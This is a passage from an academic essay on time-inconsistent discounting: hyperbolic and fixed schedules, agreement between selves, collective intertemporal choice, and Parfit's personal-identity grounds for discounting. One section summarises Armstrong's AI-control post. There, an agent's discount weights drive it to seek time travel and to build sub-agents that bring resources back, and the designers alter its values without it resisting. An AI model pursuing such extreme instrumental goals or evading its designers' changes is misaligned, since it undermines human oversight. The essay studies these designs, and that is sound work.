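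The usual remedy is a steeper power, because weights of the form 1/(1 + t)^b have a finite sum whenever b is above 1. Lattimore and Hutter suggest such weights for agents with endless lives, as do Moghimi and colleagues. The appendix to *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* proves that the total value with these weights is also finite in continuous time, as long as the rewards have an upper limit.

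Lattimore and Hutter point out that an exponent close to 1 gives a schedule with properties similar to the hyperbola's. With b = 1.1, for example, the discount rate is 114 per cent in year 0, 10.0 per cent in year 10 and 2.2 per cent in year 50. But the exponent can greatly affect what the agent does. An agent with b = 2 starts the permanent income in year 1, one with b = 1.1 waits until year 10, and one with b = 1.01 waits until about year 100. A finite sum ensures that there is a best date, but someone who chooses the exponent only to make the sum finite sets that date more or less by accident.

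Even with a steeper power, the discount rate falls towards zero as the agent ages. This is a problem for the standard methods of calculating a best policy over an endless life, which require each step to reduce the weights by at least a fixed proportion. Moghimi and colleagues avoid this by setting a minimum rate. With a minimum of 10 per cent, the agent follows the ordinary hyperbola until year 9 and discounts exponentially from then on. Its weights add to 3.93, and it starts the permanent income in year 2. The schedule is still fixed, so the selves still agree, but the agent stops growing more patient after year 9.

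### Weights on the past

A fixed schedule also assigns weights to years that are already over. Under the anchored hyperbola, year 0 has 11 times the weight of year 10. In year 10 the agent would therefore rather have had 1 extra unit in year 0 than receive 10 now, but this preference doesn't affect its choices as long as the agent can't affect the past.

In *Continually-adjusted discounted preferences*, a post about the control of AI systems, Stuart Armstrong imagines an agent that discounts at 10 per cent a year and gives time travel a 0.1 per cent chance of being possible. After about 70 years, the present has roughly 0.1 per cent of the weight of the starting year. From then on, the agent maximises expected value by looking for a way to travel back in time, so that it can do everything in the early years instead.

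Armstrong stresses that the agent is perfectly time-consistent. Its first self would want the later self to search, because the first self gives almost no weight to what the search would use up. If the schedule also covered the years before the agent existed, with larger weights for earlier years, the agent would start searching immediately in the hope of influencing the Big Bang. An agent with the anchored hyperbola would take much longer to become interested in searching, because its starting year does not have a thousand times the weight of the present until year 999.

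Armstrong proposes that the designers keep changing the schedule. At regular intervals, or even continuously, they would cut it off at the present and replace the weights of past years with zero or something very small. They would compensate the agent in utility for whatever it lost by the change, so it would have no reason to resist. He admits that the agent could build other agents to work on time travel and bring resources back to the present day, which it still cares about. He suggests reducing this risk by capping how much utility the agent can have at any one time.

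The remedy has another drawback, which Armstrong does not mention. If the past could be changed, the self in year 0 would want the self in year 70 to go back, and a self with a cut-off schedule would refuse. Lattimore and Hutter's theorem doesn't rule out this disagreement, because it compares only the weights of years still ahead. Repeatedly cutting off the past makes part of the schedule move with the present, which fixing it was supposed to prevent.

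One commenter asked whether the agent was doing anything wrong, since travelling back in time would be extremely valuable to anyone, if only because money invested earlier has longer to grow. On this view, people don't search for time machines because searching harder wouldn't make success more likely, and discounting has nothing to do with it. Someone replied that valuing the past for what one can do with it differs from valuing it for its own sake. That is correct, but the point about searching also applies to Armstrong's agent. The 0.1 per cent is the chance that time travel is possible at all. The agent should be guided by how much an extra hour of research improves its chance of travelling back, and that improvement could be far smaller.

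Another reader thought that 0.1 per cent was too high by hundreds of orders of magnitude. Armstrong answered that exponential weights would eventually make up for almost any low probability, and guessed that 100 orders of magnitude would take an extra 10,000 years. At 10 per cent a year, it would take only about 2,400. He added that he would prefer agents not to discount at all, and that he offered the remedy for designs that might need discounting in practice, such as AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal learning agent.

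### An agent that does not know the date

As long as an agent knows the date, rescaling its weights does not affect its choices. The anchored hyperbola implies that rescaling can change those choices when the agent is unsure of the date. Time travel can also make the scale of the weights matter, but losing track of the date is less far-fetched.

Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to be in year 0 or year 10, and must choose between 100 units now and 150 units in a year. It can average each option's value across the two possible years, using either the original fixed weights or weights rescaled so that the present has a weight of 1.

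| | 100 now | 150 in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Year 0, either scale | 100 | 75 |
| Year 10, fixed weights | 9.1 | 12.5 |
| Year 10, rescaled | 100 | 137.5 |
| Average, fixed weights | 54.5 | 43.75 |
| Average, rescaled | 100 | 106.25 |

With the fixed weights the agent takes the 100, and with the rescaled weights it waits. If it knew the date, it would take the 100 in year 0 and wait in year 10 under either method. The methods disagree here because the fixed weights count what is at stake in year 10 much less than what is at stake in year 0. An agent that uses the fixed weights waits only if it is more than 88 per cent sure that it is year 10, while one that rescales needs to be only 40 per cent sure.

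The two agents also differ in how much they value knowing the date. To learn it before choosing, the agent with fixed weights would immediately give up at most 3.1 units, and the agent that rescales would give up at most 12.5.

A good argument for the fixed weights is that rescaling, though harmless when the agent knows the date, can otherwise bring back the disagreement that a fixed schedule is meant to remove. Suppose the agent learns in year 0 that a coin toss will decide whether the offer comes immediately or in year 10, and that it won't know which when the offer comes. Judged in advance by the fixed weights, always taking the 100 is worth 54.5 and always waiting is worth 43.75, so the agent plans to take the 100. A later self that rescales would overturn this plan without having learned anything unexpected. Lattimore and Hutter's theorem does not cover this case, because each of their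 policies responds to the full history of past steps, and an agent that remembers every step can count them to work out the date.

An agent that wants all its selves to share one set of weights has already given up the idea that they are separate parties with a claim to equal treatment. The argument for rescaling because the self in year 10 has as much at stake as the self in year 0, and should count equally, depends on that idea.

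Exponential agents face the same problem. Suppose an agent that discounts at 10 per cent a year, and is equally unsure of the date, can take an action that immediately gains 10 units if it is year 0 but immediately loses 20 if it is year 10. If the agent's weights were fixed in year 0, the loss counts for only 7.7 units, so it acts. If it measures delays from the present, the loss counts for the full 20, so it declines. The two methods lead to the same choices as long as the agent knows the date.

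The coin-toss argument does not help an agent that knows the calendar year but not its own anchor date. Suppose it is 2030 and the agent's anchor is equally likely to be 2020 or 2030. The weights for this year and the next are again either 1/11 and 1/12 or 1 and 1/2, but each pair now belongs to a different schedule. The agent does not know which schedule is its own, so it cannot ask what that schedule would have recommended in advance.

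## Which self sets the schedule

Every fixed schedule makes an agent's present and future selves agree, so an agent that doesn't know its own anchor date can't find it by looking for the schedule that produces agreement. An agent that decides to stop measuring delays from the present therefore still has to choose a schedule, and its selves would choose differently.

### The case for the present self

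The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy argues that the present self should freeze its current weights and pass them on to later selves. She was commenting on Armstrong's *Resolving human inconsistency in a simple model* (2017), a short post about how to repair a person whose preferences keep resetting. She reasons that an agent designing a new agent usually serves its current values best by giving the new agent those same values, and that an agent's later selves are in the new agent's position.

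Suppose the hyperbolic agent with k = 1 decides in year 0 which discount schedule its later selves will use. It knows that in year 10 it will choose between 100 units immediately and 150 units a year later.

| | Anchored in year 0 | Anchored in year 10 | Delays always counted from the present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice in year 10 | waits for 150 | takes 100 | takes 100 |
| Value to the self in year 0 | 12.5 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
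| Value to an unbound self in year 10 | 75 | 100 | 100 |

The self in year 0 does best by anchoring the schedule in its own year. The same holds for other choices, because a successor with exactly its weights will always choose as it would have chosen, while a successor with different relative weights sometimes won't. (Kosoy's "usually" leaves room for cases in which other people respond to the weights themselves, as when a lender offers better terms to patient customers.)

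If the self in year 0 judges its successors by what they will bring about, it has to hand on the list of dated weights rather than the rule "discount from now". One could object that the agent's current values are that rule, so handing it on preserves them just as well, but the last column of the table shows the rule, and the self in year 0 ranks it below the anchored schedule.

But an unbound self in year 10 can make the same argument, since by its current values it does best to anchor the hyperbola in year 10. Each self that uses the argument will therefore arrive at a different schedule. The first self able to act on it decides for all the others, though the argument gives no reason to think that this self is right.

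The later selves will approve of whichever schedule binds them, so their approval doesn't help decide which self should set it. If the agent had frozen its weights in year 3 or year 7 instead, all the selves after that would have approved of that schedule too.

Which self acts first may also be an accident. Suppose the agent can have 100 units in year 1 or 160 in year 2. If it freezes its discount weights in year 0, the options count for 50 and 53.3, so it waits for the 160. If it freezes them in year 1, the options count for 100 and 80, so it takes the 100. Similarly, a person who first hears of fixed schedules at forty would be bound by the weights they had at forty only because that is when they heard of the idea.

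Kosoy could fairly reply that she was asking what is rational for an agent deciding now, which has only its present values to guide it. Her argument seems right as advice to that agent, but it gives a later self with different weights no reason to accept the result. If the freezing is incomplete and such a self appears, then by the same argument, it would be rational for that self to undo the earlier self's work.

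### A person with two kinds of reward

Armstrong's post contains a case in which freezing the weights has an unattractive result. He imagines a person who receives two kinds of reward. The long-term reward L keeps most of its importance when it is far away, while the short-term reward S fades quickly with delay. At turn t the person's value is

V at t = the sum, over all delays n from 0 onward, of a^n × L(t + n) + b^n × S(t + n),

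where b is smaller than a. Either reward alone would give the person an exponential schedule and no reversals. With both, the exchange rate between the two rewards depends on how far off they are, so the person's plans change as the moment approaches.

Suppose a is 0.99 and b is 0.5, and every evening the person can either go out, for 10 units of short-term reward, or practise the piano, for 4 units of long-term reward.

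| Turns ahead | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Going out | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| Practising | 4 | 3.96 | 3.92 | 3.80 | 3.62 |

The person always plans to start practising the evening after next, but goes out each time that evening comes. Armstrong adds that such people presumably then berate themselves for lacking discipline.

If the person freezes the weights at turn 0, they follow the table as a schedule, going out on the first two evenings and practising on every evening after that. By turn 10, a unit of short-term reward counts only 1/926 as much as a unit of long-term reward, since (0.99/0.5)^10 is 926. An evening out would have to bring more than 3,700 units to be worth skipping practice. Armstrong objects that freezing destroys one of the person's sources of reward almost entirely.

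By its own standards, the self that freezes the weights loses nothing of value, because it never cared much about evenings out ten turns away. The loss is real only if later selves' valuations also count, or if the present self cares about the shape of its life in a way the formula leaves out. The symmetry is also more awkward than it was with the hyperbola, because each self that could do its own freezing would keep its short-term pleasures and take them away from its successors. A self at turn 10, for example, would go out at turns 10 and 11 and abolish evenings out for every later self.

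Armstrong considers two alternatives. One is to give both rewards the same discount factor, so that their relative weights are the same at every delay. This makes the person consistent, but an evening out now always outweighs practice by 10 to 4. Ten turns ahead, the short-term reward counts 926 times as much relative to the long-term one as it did before. Armstrong objects that the person's long-term plans would then put the short-term reward first, which the person never wanted. He leaves open which factor to use. If it were 0.5, anything ten turns away, including the piano, would also have less than a thousandth of the weight it would have now.

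The other alternative starts from how the person lives. Armstrong supposes that people have a story about themselves, in which the short-term rewards may be a sin, an indulgence or a quirk. Someone who sees them as a sin can freeze the weights and be rid of them. Someone who sees them as an indulgence may want slightly fewer than before, and someone who sees them as a quirk may want about as many. One would observe what the person does in typical circumstances, then design a consistent reward that produces much the same mix more efficiently. Armstrong thinks this makes sense for humans, because we define ourselves largely by what we do and experience. But this approach requires treating the agent as though it had such a story, which his formula doesn't contain. Working out a reward from someone's behaviour is also a separate research problem.

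Another difficulty is that a pattern of life depends on what was available. If a person went out one evening in five because that was all they could do, they may have wanted to go out now and then, or whenever possible. In a livelier town, those two wishes would lead to different behavior. Someone also has to decide whether going out is a sin or a quirk. If the present self decides, it is setting the schedule again, though perhaps with more thought for how the other selves will live.

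### Accepting how later selves will discount

In a 2012 post, abramdemski predicted that a hyperbolic agent would fix its curve to a date. The same post also describes the opposite way to reach agreement, in which the present self accepts how its later selves will discount instead of forcing them to share its weights.

With the hyperbola k = 1, every self values the next year at half its own. If the present self accepts that all its successors will do this, it gives year 1 a weight of 1/2, year 2 a weight of 1/4 because the self in year 1 will halve its value, year 3 a weight of 1/8, and so on. This is an exponential schedule with a discount rate of 100 per cent, and it gives year 10 a weight of 1/1024 instead of the hyperbola's 1/11. Under this schedule, 100 in year 10 has a present value of 0.098 and 150 in year 11 has a present value of 0.073, and every self prefers the 100.

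The selves now agree because the first one has given up its plan to wait, but it hasn't adopted everything its successors want. The self in year 10 would prefer to give year 20 a weight of 1/11, while the accepted schedule gives it only 1/1024. That schedule matches each self's attitude to the coming year and overrides its attitude to everything later. A different schedule could equally well match the selves' patience about distant years and override their impatience about the next one.

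For this reason abramdemski suspects that people can settle at almost any discount rate. Some learn to make and keep very long plans, while others learn to "seize the day". The most extreme view, which he associates with mystics, is that the present moment matters infinitely more than anything else. He considers it coherent but biologically impossible to live by. A person's rate would depend on something other than the wish to be consistent, so this route needs an outside reason to pick a rate, just as the other route needs one to pick an anchor.

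The economist Millner considers experts who disagree about the ethics of discounting public projects. He shows that if they refuse to impose their opinions on others, they must agree on the ethical parameters. His experts are separate people, though, and a self that adopts its later selves' impatience may just be letting them impose their opinions on it.

### Valuing later selves' own welfare

A milder way to respect later selves is to care about their welfare by their own standards. Sáez-Martí and Weibull (2002), in *Welfare Foundations of Discounting*, argue that a rational, forward-looking agent should do this. The usual discounted sum counts only v(t), how good things are in year t. But the self in year t also looks ahead, so its welfare, V(t), includes what it expects later. Galperti and Strulovici (2013), in *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*, give the example of a trip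 to Hawaii in two weeks. Next week's self will already be better off because it expects the trip, and someone who cares about that self should take this into account.

Write q(n) for the weight that a self gives to the welfare of the self n years later. Then

V(0) = v(0) + q(1) × V(1) + q(2) × V(2) + …

Expanding the later selves' welfare turns this into an ordinary discounted sum. Year 1 has weight q(1). Year 2 has weight q(2) + q(1)², because it matters to the present self both directly and through the self in year 1. Relative to year 1, the present self gives year 2 the weight q(1) + q(2)/q(1), while the self in year 1 gives it q(1). The two selves agree exactly when q(2) is zero.

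Galperti and Strulovici prove this in general for an agent with the same preferences at every date. The agent's selves agree if and only if each cares directly about its own year and the next self's welfare, and nothing else. Galperti and Strulovici compare these selves to grandparents who care about a grandchild only because the child's happiness makes the parents happy.

Suppose instead that the agent gives the next self's welfare a weight of 0.4, the one after that 0.16, then 0.064, multiplying by 0.4 each time. The resulting weights on the years are 0.4, 0.32, 0.256 and so on. Sáez-Martí and Weibull show that welfare weights of this form always produce quasi-hyperbolic discounting with β = 1/2. If the agent is offered 100 units in year 1 or 150 in year 2, it plans in year 0 to wait (40 against 48). In year 1 it takes the 100 instead (100 against 60), reversing its preference because it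 cares about the welfare of every later self.

Galperti and Strulovici conclude that inconsistency should be the rule, since caring about only the next self seems too narrow. On their account, even a quasi-hyperbolic agent need not be seen as overweighting the present. With the values Laibson plots (β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99), that agent makes the same choices as one that gives the welfare of its next three selves weights of 0.594, 0.235 and 0.093.

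The word "narrow" is a little misleading, however, because an agent can care directly about a distant self and still give almost no weight to what happens to it. The agent that cares directly about all its later selves, with weights starting at 0.4, gives year 50 a weight of less than 0.00001. An exponential agent with a rate of 1 per cent gives year 50 a weight of 0.61, even though it cares directly about only the next self's welfare.

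Some schedules don't allow this kind of respect. If an agent gives the next two years weights of 0.9 and 0.5, then q(2) is 0.5 − 0.81, or −0.31. Other things equal, the agent wants its self two years ahead to be worse off, which Sáez-Martí and Weibull call "spite". They report a proof by the mathematician Ulf Persson that spite does not arise if the discount rate never rises with delay. The hyperbola with k = 1 meets this condition, and its welfare weights for the next three selves are 1/2, 1/12 and 1/24.

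A fixed schedule fits the picture too, if the weight on the next self's welfare can vary with the date. Galperti and Strulovici show that these one-step weights multiply. For the hyperbola anchored in year 0, they are 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, and their product, 1/4, is the weight of year 3. This makes a fixed schedule look less like something forced on later selves, because each self decides how much the rest of its life counts against the current year and leaves the ranking within the rest to the next self. But the series has to start in some year, and it starts in year 0 only because the hyperbola is anchored there.

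In *Time Discounting and Time Consistency*, Dimitri and van Eijck look for schedules that combine concern for several later selves with consistency. Their agent receives one unit every period for ever. They call it consistent if every self has the same welfare, no matter how far ahead it switches from counting payoffs to counting later selves' welfare. Some schedules that fall in steps satisfy this, such as 1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.32, 0.32 and so on. Dimitri and van Eijck add that such an agent is also consistent in the ordinary sense if it reconsiders only at fixed intervals. This is true for outcomes after the date of reconsideration, but not for an outcome on that date. With these weights, the agent in year 0 prefers 150 in year 3 to 100 in year 2 (48 against 40), but in year 2, one full step later, it prefers the 100 (100 against 60).

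### Combining different discount rates

Economists have studied a related problem in which several people with different discount rates must make one decision together. *Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) describes a household of two. Constantine multiplies a reward's value by 0.5 for each day of delay, and Patience multiplies it by 0.8. Each is consistent over time, and the household chooses the option with the larger total of their discounted values.

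| | 10 units on the earlier day | 15 units a day later |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier day is today | 20 | 19.5 |
| Earlier day is tomorrow | 13 | 13.35 |

The household takes the 10 today but would wait for the 15 if both were a day later. If it recalculates the sum of the two valuations each morning, it will plan to wait and then change its mind.

Jackson and Yariv prove that this is hard to avoid. Suppose a method of combining preferences respects unanimity, so that the group prefers whatever all its members prefer. If the members' discount rates differ, the method is either inconsistent over time or dictatorial, meaning that it follows one member and ignores the rest. (Some later writers escape by weakening the unanimity condition. *Decreasing Impatience* (2021) mentions Feng and Ke, and Hayashi and Lombardi.)

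Voting does no better. Suppose three parties with daily discount factors of 0, 0.5 and 1 vote on three plans, each giving them some units on three successive days.

| Plan | Value at factor 0 | Value at factor 0.5 | Value at factor 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 11, 12, 0 | 11 | 17 | 23 |
| B: 10, 6, 12 | 10 | 16 | 28 |
| C: 12, 0, 12 | 12 | 15 | 24 |

A beats B by two votes to one, B beats C, and C beats A, so the votes form a cycle. *Collective dynamic choice* (2015), the published version of Jackson and Yariv's paper, proves that voting methods without a dictator produce cycles of this kind.

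Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, reply that the impossibility depends on Jackson and Yariv's definition of consistency, which implicitly requires time invariance as well. Without that requirement, a group can be consistent and still take all its members' preferences into account, provided their influence changes over time in a particular way.

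Suppose member i has influence W(i) today and discount factor d(i). The group's weight on an outcome n + 1 days away is then the sum of W(i) × d(i)^(n + 1) over all members. Tomorrow the same outcome will be n days away, and its weight relative to other outcomes will be unchanged if each member's influence has become W(i) × d(i). So the group must multiply each member's influence by that member's discount factor every day, and it can then rescale the total to 1. Constantine and Patience start with equal influence, and on day 1 they have 38 and 62 per cent. The household then values the 15 units at 10.27, compared with 10 for not waiting, so it waits as planned. By day 10, Constantine has less than 1 per cent of the influence.

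Millner and Heal remark that a group of this kind behaves as if time had a fixed origin. If influence stays constant, the group is time-invariant but not time-consistent. It can be both only if all the members with influence share a discount rate. Ma (2023), in a correction to *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, notes that their rule for changing influence is strictly necessary only when all the discount rates are different. For example, two equally patient members with the same tastes could trade influence without affecting the group's choices.

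A group's discounting can match an anchored schedule exactly. Jackson and Yariv note that a group discounts hyperbolically if its members' discount factors are spread evenly. If the factors range from 0 to 1, the average weight at a delay of n years is exactly 1/(1 + n), the hyperbola with k = 1. If the members keep equal influence, the group applies that hyperbola afresh each year and reverses its plans. If their influence changes by Millner and Heal's rule, the group's weights in year s are proportional to 1/(1 + s + n), which is the same hyperbola anchored in year 0.

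So as the anchored agent grows more patient, influence shifts from its impatient members to its patient ones. Members with factors above 0.9 have 10 per cent of the influence in year 0 and 69 per cent in year 10, while those with factors below 0.5 fall from 50 per cent to 0.05 per cent. In Sozou's model of an unknown risk, the same shift came from learning, but here it happens only because time has passed. Armstrong's frozen person is a case with two members, and the factor of 926 is how much influence the short-term reward has lost by turn 10.

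In Jackson and Yariv's laboratory experiments, subjects chose payments for other people whose discount factors differed from one another. Three quarters of the subjects were biased towards the present, and fewer than 2 per cent were consistent by Jackson and Yariv's definition. Millner and Heal object that subjects made each choice only once, so the experiments can't show whether they would have changed their minds later. They prefer a study of household spending by Adams and colleagues, which offers considerable support for the idea that households have consistent preferences in which each member's influence shifts over time.

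### Motives and selves as the parties

Jackson and Yariv suggest that the parties may also be different motives within one person, each consistent. The results then apply directly, because a person's motives can coexist for years. It is less clear that the results apply to selves, which come one after another. Millner and Heal give two examples of the difference.

In the first, twin sisters inherit a fortune on their sixtieth birthday and a planner divides it equally. Ten years later the impatient sister has spent most of her share and the patient one has saved. A planner with time-invariant preferences would look only at what remains and divide it equally again, so the saver would pay for her sister's spending. Millner and Heal expect most people to find this unfair, because the impatient sister has already had her share and the date of the bequest is a natural point to start counting from.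 In their terms, reducing a member's influence over the future is equivalent to giving that member's whole life a constant weight from the starting date.

In the second, a country discovers oil that will last for generations, and the citizens alive in each period decide how much to extract. Each generation weighs its members' opinions afresh, so Millner and Heal find time invariance the more plausible description of what would happen, though they don't claim it would be right. A consistent alternative would use fixed weights to add up the lifetime welfare of everyone, whenever they were born, but the living would have to set aside their own views about how much later generations matter.

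The self in year 10 is more like a later generation than like the impatient twin. It wasn't there in year 0 to spend anything, so it had no early pleasure to make up for its loss of influence. Armstrong's model allows both descriptions. The short-term reward can be treated as a lasting motive whose share was used up on two evenings out, as the impatient twin's was. But if each evening's self is a separate party, the self at turn 10 has had nothing. So whether freezing is fair to anyone depends partly on whether later selves count as separate people for this purpose.

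Pettigrew proposes that an agent in this position treat itself as a collective of selves with different values. He reached this view while deciding whether to adopt a child, since becoming a parent might change what he cared about. Applied to discounting, this means weighting each self's valuations by its share of influence and adding them up. Suppose the selves of years 0, 1 and 2 all use the hyperbola k = 1 from their own present, ignore the past and have equal influence. Year 1 then gets 1/2 from the first self and 1 from the second, or 1.5 in all. Year 2 gets 1/3 + 1/2 + 1, or 1.83. These totals form a fixed schedule that all three selves can use.

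However, the earlier selves must keep their influence after their time has passed. Under this schedule, 130 units in year 1 beat 100 in year 2 by 195 to 183. If the first self's influence lapses in year 1, the two remaining selves give the years weights of 1 and 1.5, so the 100 units win by 150 to 130 and the reversal returns, this time in favour of waiting. It is also odd that the schedule gives later years more weight merely because more selves have had time to look forward to them.

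The result changes again if later selves also care about the past, as when people come to regret how much they once spent. Caplin and Leahy (2004) argue in *The social discount rate* that policymakers should then be more patient than private citizens, whose choices define the most short-sighted Pareto optimum (an outcome that nobody can improve for one self without making it worse for another). Suppose the selves in years 0 and 10 each give their own year a weight of 1 and the other's year a weight of 1/11. If the first self decides alone, year 10 counts one eleventh as much as year 0. If both have equal influence, each year gets a total weight of 12/11, and the agent doesn't discount between them at all.

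Someone still has to set the shares. If the self in year 0 sets them by its own weights, it gives itself all the influence, which is again Kosoy's answer. Equal shares, though seemingly more neutral, also require a choice of scale, because the selves' weights have no common unit and doubling one self's numbers doubles its influence on the total. Both examples with equal influence set each self's weight on its own year at 1. If each self's weights on all the years ahead had to add up to the same total instead, a self near the end of a finite life would put far more weight on each of its few remaining years, and equal shares would produce a different schedule.

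## Personal identity and the reasons for discounting

How much say a later self should have depends partly on how far it counts as a separate person. In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) argues that the ties between a person and their later selves come in degrees, and that a person may care less about a distant self because fewer of those ties will remain. On this view, a discount weight depends on the tie between two selves rather than on the date, so weights that suit the first self may not suit a later one.

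### Connectedness and continuity

Psychological connectedness consists of direct ties between a person at one time and at another, such as remembering an earlier experience, carrying out an earlier intention, or still having an old belief or character trait. Two selves can share thousands of such ties or only one. Parfit calls connectedness strong if the number of ties over any day is at least half the number that hold over every day in the lives of nearly all actual people.

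Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. A woman of sixty may remember little of being twenty and want few of the same things, so she is only weakly connected to her younger self. But she is strongly connected to who she was yesterday, and was strongly connected then to who she was the day before, and so on back through forty years. She is therefore continuous with her twenty-year-old self. Unlike connectedness, continuity does not weaken over time, because the chain is either complete or broken.

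Parfit uses continuity to define when someone is the same person, because identity is transitive and strong connectedness is not. But he denies that identity is what matters. He imagines dividing into two people who both have his memories and character. He thinks that neither would be him, but that his relation to each would contain everything worth having in ordinary survival. He concludes that connectedness and continuity are what matter.

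### Why one might care less about a distant self

Parfit's argument for discounting is short:

1. Connectedness is one of the two relations that give people a reason for special concern about their own future.
2. Connectedness is nearly always weaker over longer periods.
3. It can be rational to care less when one of the grounds for caring holds to a lesser degree.
4. So it can be rational to care less about one's more distant future.

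A defender of equal concern might reply that all the parts of my future are equally mine. Parfit thinks this is true but trivial. The birds outside his window share an ancestor with him, so in one sense they are his relatives just as his children are. But if he left most of his money to his children, being related to him would not entitle his distant cousins or the birds to equal shares.

The third premise is harder to defend. Parfit admits that he begged the question when he earlier supported it with the general principle that a weaker relation may always matter less. A critic can say that connectedness is an exception, at least for the changes that happen in ordinary lives. Parfit later argues that if connectedness is one of only two reasons for concern, it cannot be irrational to care less when there is much less connectedness. That seems plausible, but it adds little to the premise.

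The argument also gives little support to the steep early discounting of a hyperbola, which halves the weight of the next year when k = 1. Parfit says his discount rate will seldom apply over the near future. His ties to himself tomorrow are not much closer than his ties to himself next month, and perhaps not very much closer than those to himself next year, though they are far closer than those to himself in forty years.

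### Whether weak ties make pain matter less

The philosopher Jeff McMahan supports this kind of discounting with a thought experiment, which Podgorski discusses. You are twenty and have a disease that will kill you within five years. A treatment would give you about sixty more happy years, but it would erase all your memories and radically change your character and values. McMahan expects most people to doubt that taking the treatment would be rational, and he thinks this is because the person afterwards would have such weak ties to you.

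Podgorski would take the treatment. He adds that someone who refused might be giving priority to their present goals, such as finishing a project or spending five years with the people they love now. They could do that without thinking that pleasure counts for less when a self with different goals feels it.

Podgorski's own example separates the two explanations. Jekyll needs a painful operation and a pill that will take away his memories and alter his personality for a day. The operation lasts one hour if he has it before taking the pill and two hours if he has it while the pill is working. If weak ties are enough to make someone give up decades of happy life for five years, they should be enough to make Jekyll choose the two-hour operation. Podgorski thinks Jekyll should clearly choose the one-hour operation.

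This is a good objection to discounting pain by overall connectedness. It is less damaging to discounting in general, because a later self's projects may depend on values the present self doesn't share, whereas almost any self wants to avoid pain. Podgorski suggests a better theory might discount each later concern separately, according to the present self's relation to that concern. He doubts it would justify much discounting of pleasure and pain.

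He also asks why a later self's different beliefs should justify discounting its happiness, when it would be morally suspect to discount another person's happiness for that reason. The philosopher Dale Dorsey gives a different defence, comparing concern for nearby selves with the extra concern people have for family and friends. Podgorski replies that the usual grounds for that partiality don't carry over. For example, a child may owe its parents gratitude for raising it, but nobody owes next year's self gratitude for anything it has done.

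### Traits that fade at different rates

Suppose, despite these doubts, that an agent does set its weights by connectedness. Half of its traits are permanent. Half of the others fade each year, and new traits of the same fading kind take their place. The tie between two selves is the share of the earlier self's traits that the later self still has. After one year it is 0.5 + 0.25, or 0.75, and after two years it is 0.5 + 0.125, or 0.625. At a delay of n years it is

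c(n) = 1/2 + 1/2 × (1/2)^n.

The self in year 0 fixes a schedule that matches its own ties. The table compares that schedule with the ties of the self in year 1.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule, and ties of the self in year 0 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.563 | 0.516 |
| Fixed schedule, rescaled in year 1 | 1 | 0.833 | 0.75 | 0.688 |
| Ties of the self in year 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.531 |

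Under the fixed schedule, the self in year 1 has to give year 2 a weight of 0.625/0.75, or 0.83, although its own tie to year 2 is only 0.75. Suppose it can have 100 units in year 1 or 125 in year 2. Under the fixed schedule it should wait, because the 125 units count for 104.2. The self in year 0 also wanted it to wait, since it valued the later option at 78.1 and the earlier one at 75. But if the self in year 1 went by its own ties, it would take the 100 units, because the 125 would count for only 93.8.

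The selves agree only because the later self uses weights that no longer match the ties between selves, which were the reason for discounting. The mismatch grows with time. In year 10, the fixed schedule gives the coming year 99.95 per cent of the weight of the present, even though a quarter of the agent's traits will fade during that year, as in every other year.

The mismatch arises because the traits that last from year 0 to year 1 are unusually durable. Two thirds of them are permanent, compared with half of all the traits the agent has in year 1. The first self's tie to year 2 depends only on these surviving traits, while the year 1 self's tie also depends on new traits, which may soon be lost. If lost traits were not replaced, the self in year 1 would have only the surviving traits, and its tie to year 2 would be 0.83. A fixed schedule would then be right for every self, but only because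 each self would consist entirely of traits left over from the one before.

If all traits fade at one constant rate, discounting is exponential and the conflict disappears, even when new traits arrive. Suppose half of all traits fade each year. The first self's ties to years 1 and 2 are then 0.5 and 0.25. Under the fixed schedule, the self in year 1 gives year 2 a weight of 0.25/0.5, or 0.5, which equals that self's own tie to year 2.

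The rate of fading could also vary with the date, provided that all traits are equally likely to fade in any given year. For example, every trait might have a 40 per cent chance of fading in each year of adolescence and a 5 per cent chance in each year after that. Older traits are then no more durable than new ones, so the tie across several years is the product of the ties across each year. Every fixed schedule meets this condition, so an uneven one can match every self's ties. The hyperbola with k = 1 anchored in year 0 would suit a person whose traits each had a 1 in 2 chance of fading in the first year, a 1 in 3 chance in the second and a 1 in 12 chance in the eleventh. Year 0 would then be when that person's character began to settle, so it would not be an arbitrary label.

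Real psychological ties are unlikely to be so regular, since a sense of humour usually outlasts the memory of a lunch. They may also depend on how the date and the delay interact. Callender (2022), in *Is Discounting for Tense Rational?*, notes that Strotz's standard model has one function for distance from the present and another for calendar time, with no interaction between them. But a person might discount the future more sharply at one age than at another.

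### Ahmed's argument against Parfit

Ahmed turns the mismatch between fading ties into an argument that Parfit's reasons can justify only an irrational form of discounting. It can be set out in six steps:

1. An agent that follows Parfit sets its weights by connectedness, or by an average of connectedness and continuity.
2. A tie that has lasted so far is as likely to break in one short interval as in any other of equal length.
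3. Some kinds of tie break faster than others.
4. The agent discounts in the same way at every date.
5. So the agent's selves disagree, and a dealer can exploit it.
6. An agent open to such exploitation is plausibly irrational.

The second premise means that each kind of tie, taken alone, fades at a constant rate. If a share q₁ of the first kind lasts through each period, a share q₂ of the second, and so on, and the kinds have importance λ₁, λ₂ and so on, then the weight at a delay of n periods is

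w(n) = λ₁ × q₁ⁿ + λ₂ × q₂ⁿ + …

The ratio between successive weights, w(n + 1)/w(n), is an average of the q's in which each kind of tie counts in proportion to how much of it remains after n periods. The fragile ties count for less as n grows, so the ratio rises unless all the q's are equal. Ahmed compares the ties to a lump of polonium and uranium, which decays quickly until most of the polonium has gone.

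In his numerical example, memories and character traits are equally important, but half of the remaining memories and a fifth of the remaining traits disappear every day. He knows this is unrealistically fast. A one-day delay multiplies an outcome's value by 0.65 if the delay starts now, 0.68 if it starts tomorrow and 0.72 if it starts the day after. The figure slowly approaches 0.8, the daily survival rate of character traits. An agent that applies this schedule afresh each day will reverse some of its choices.

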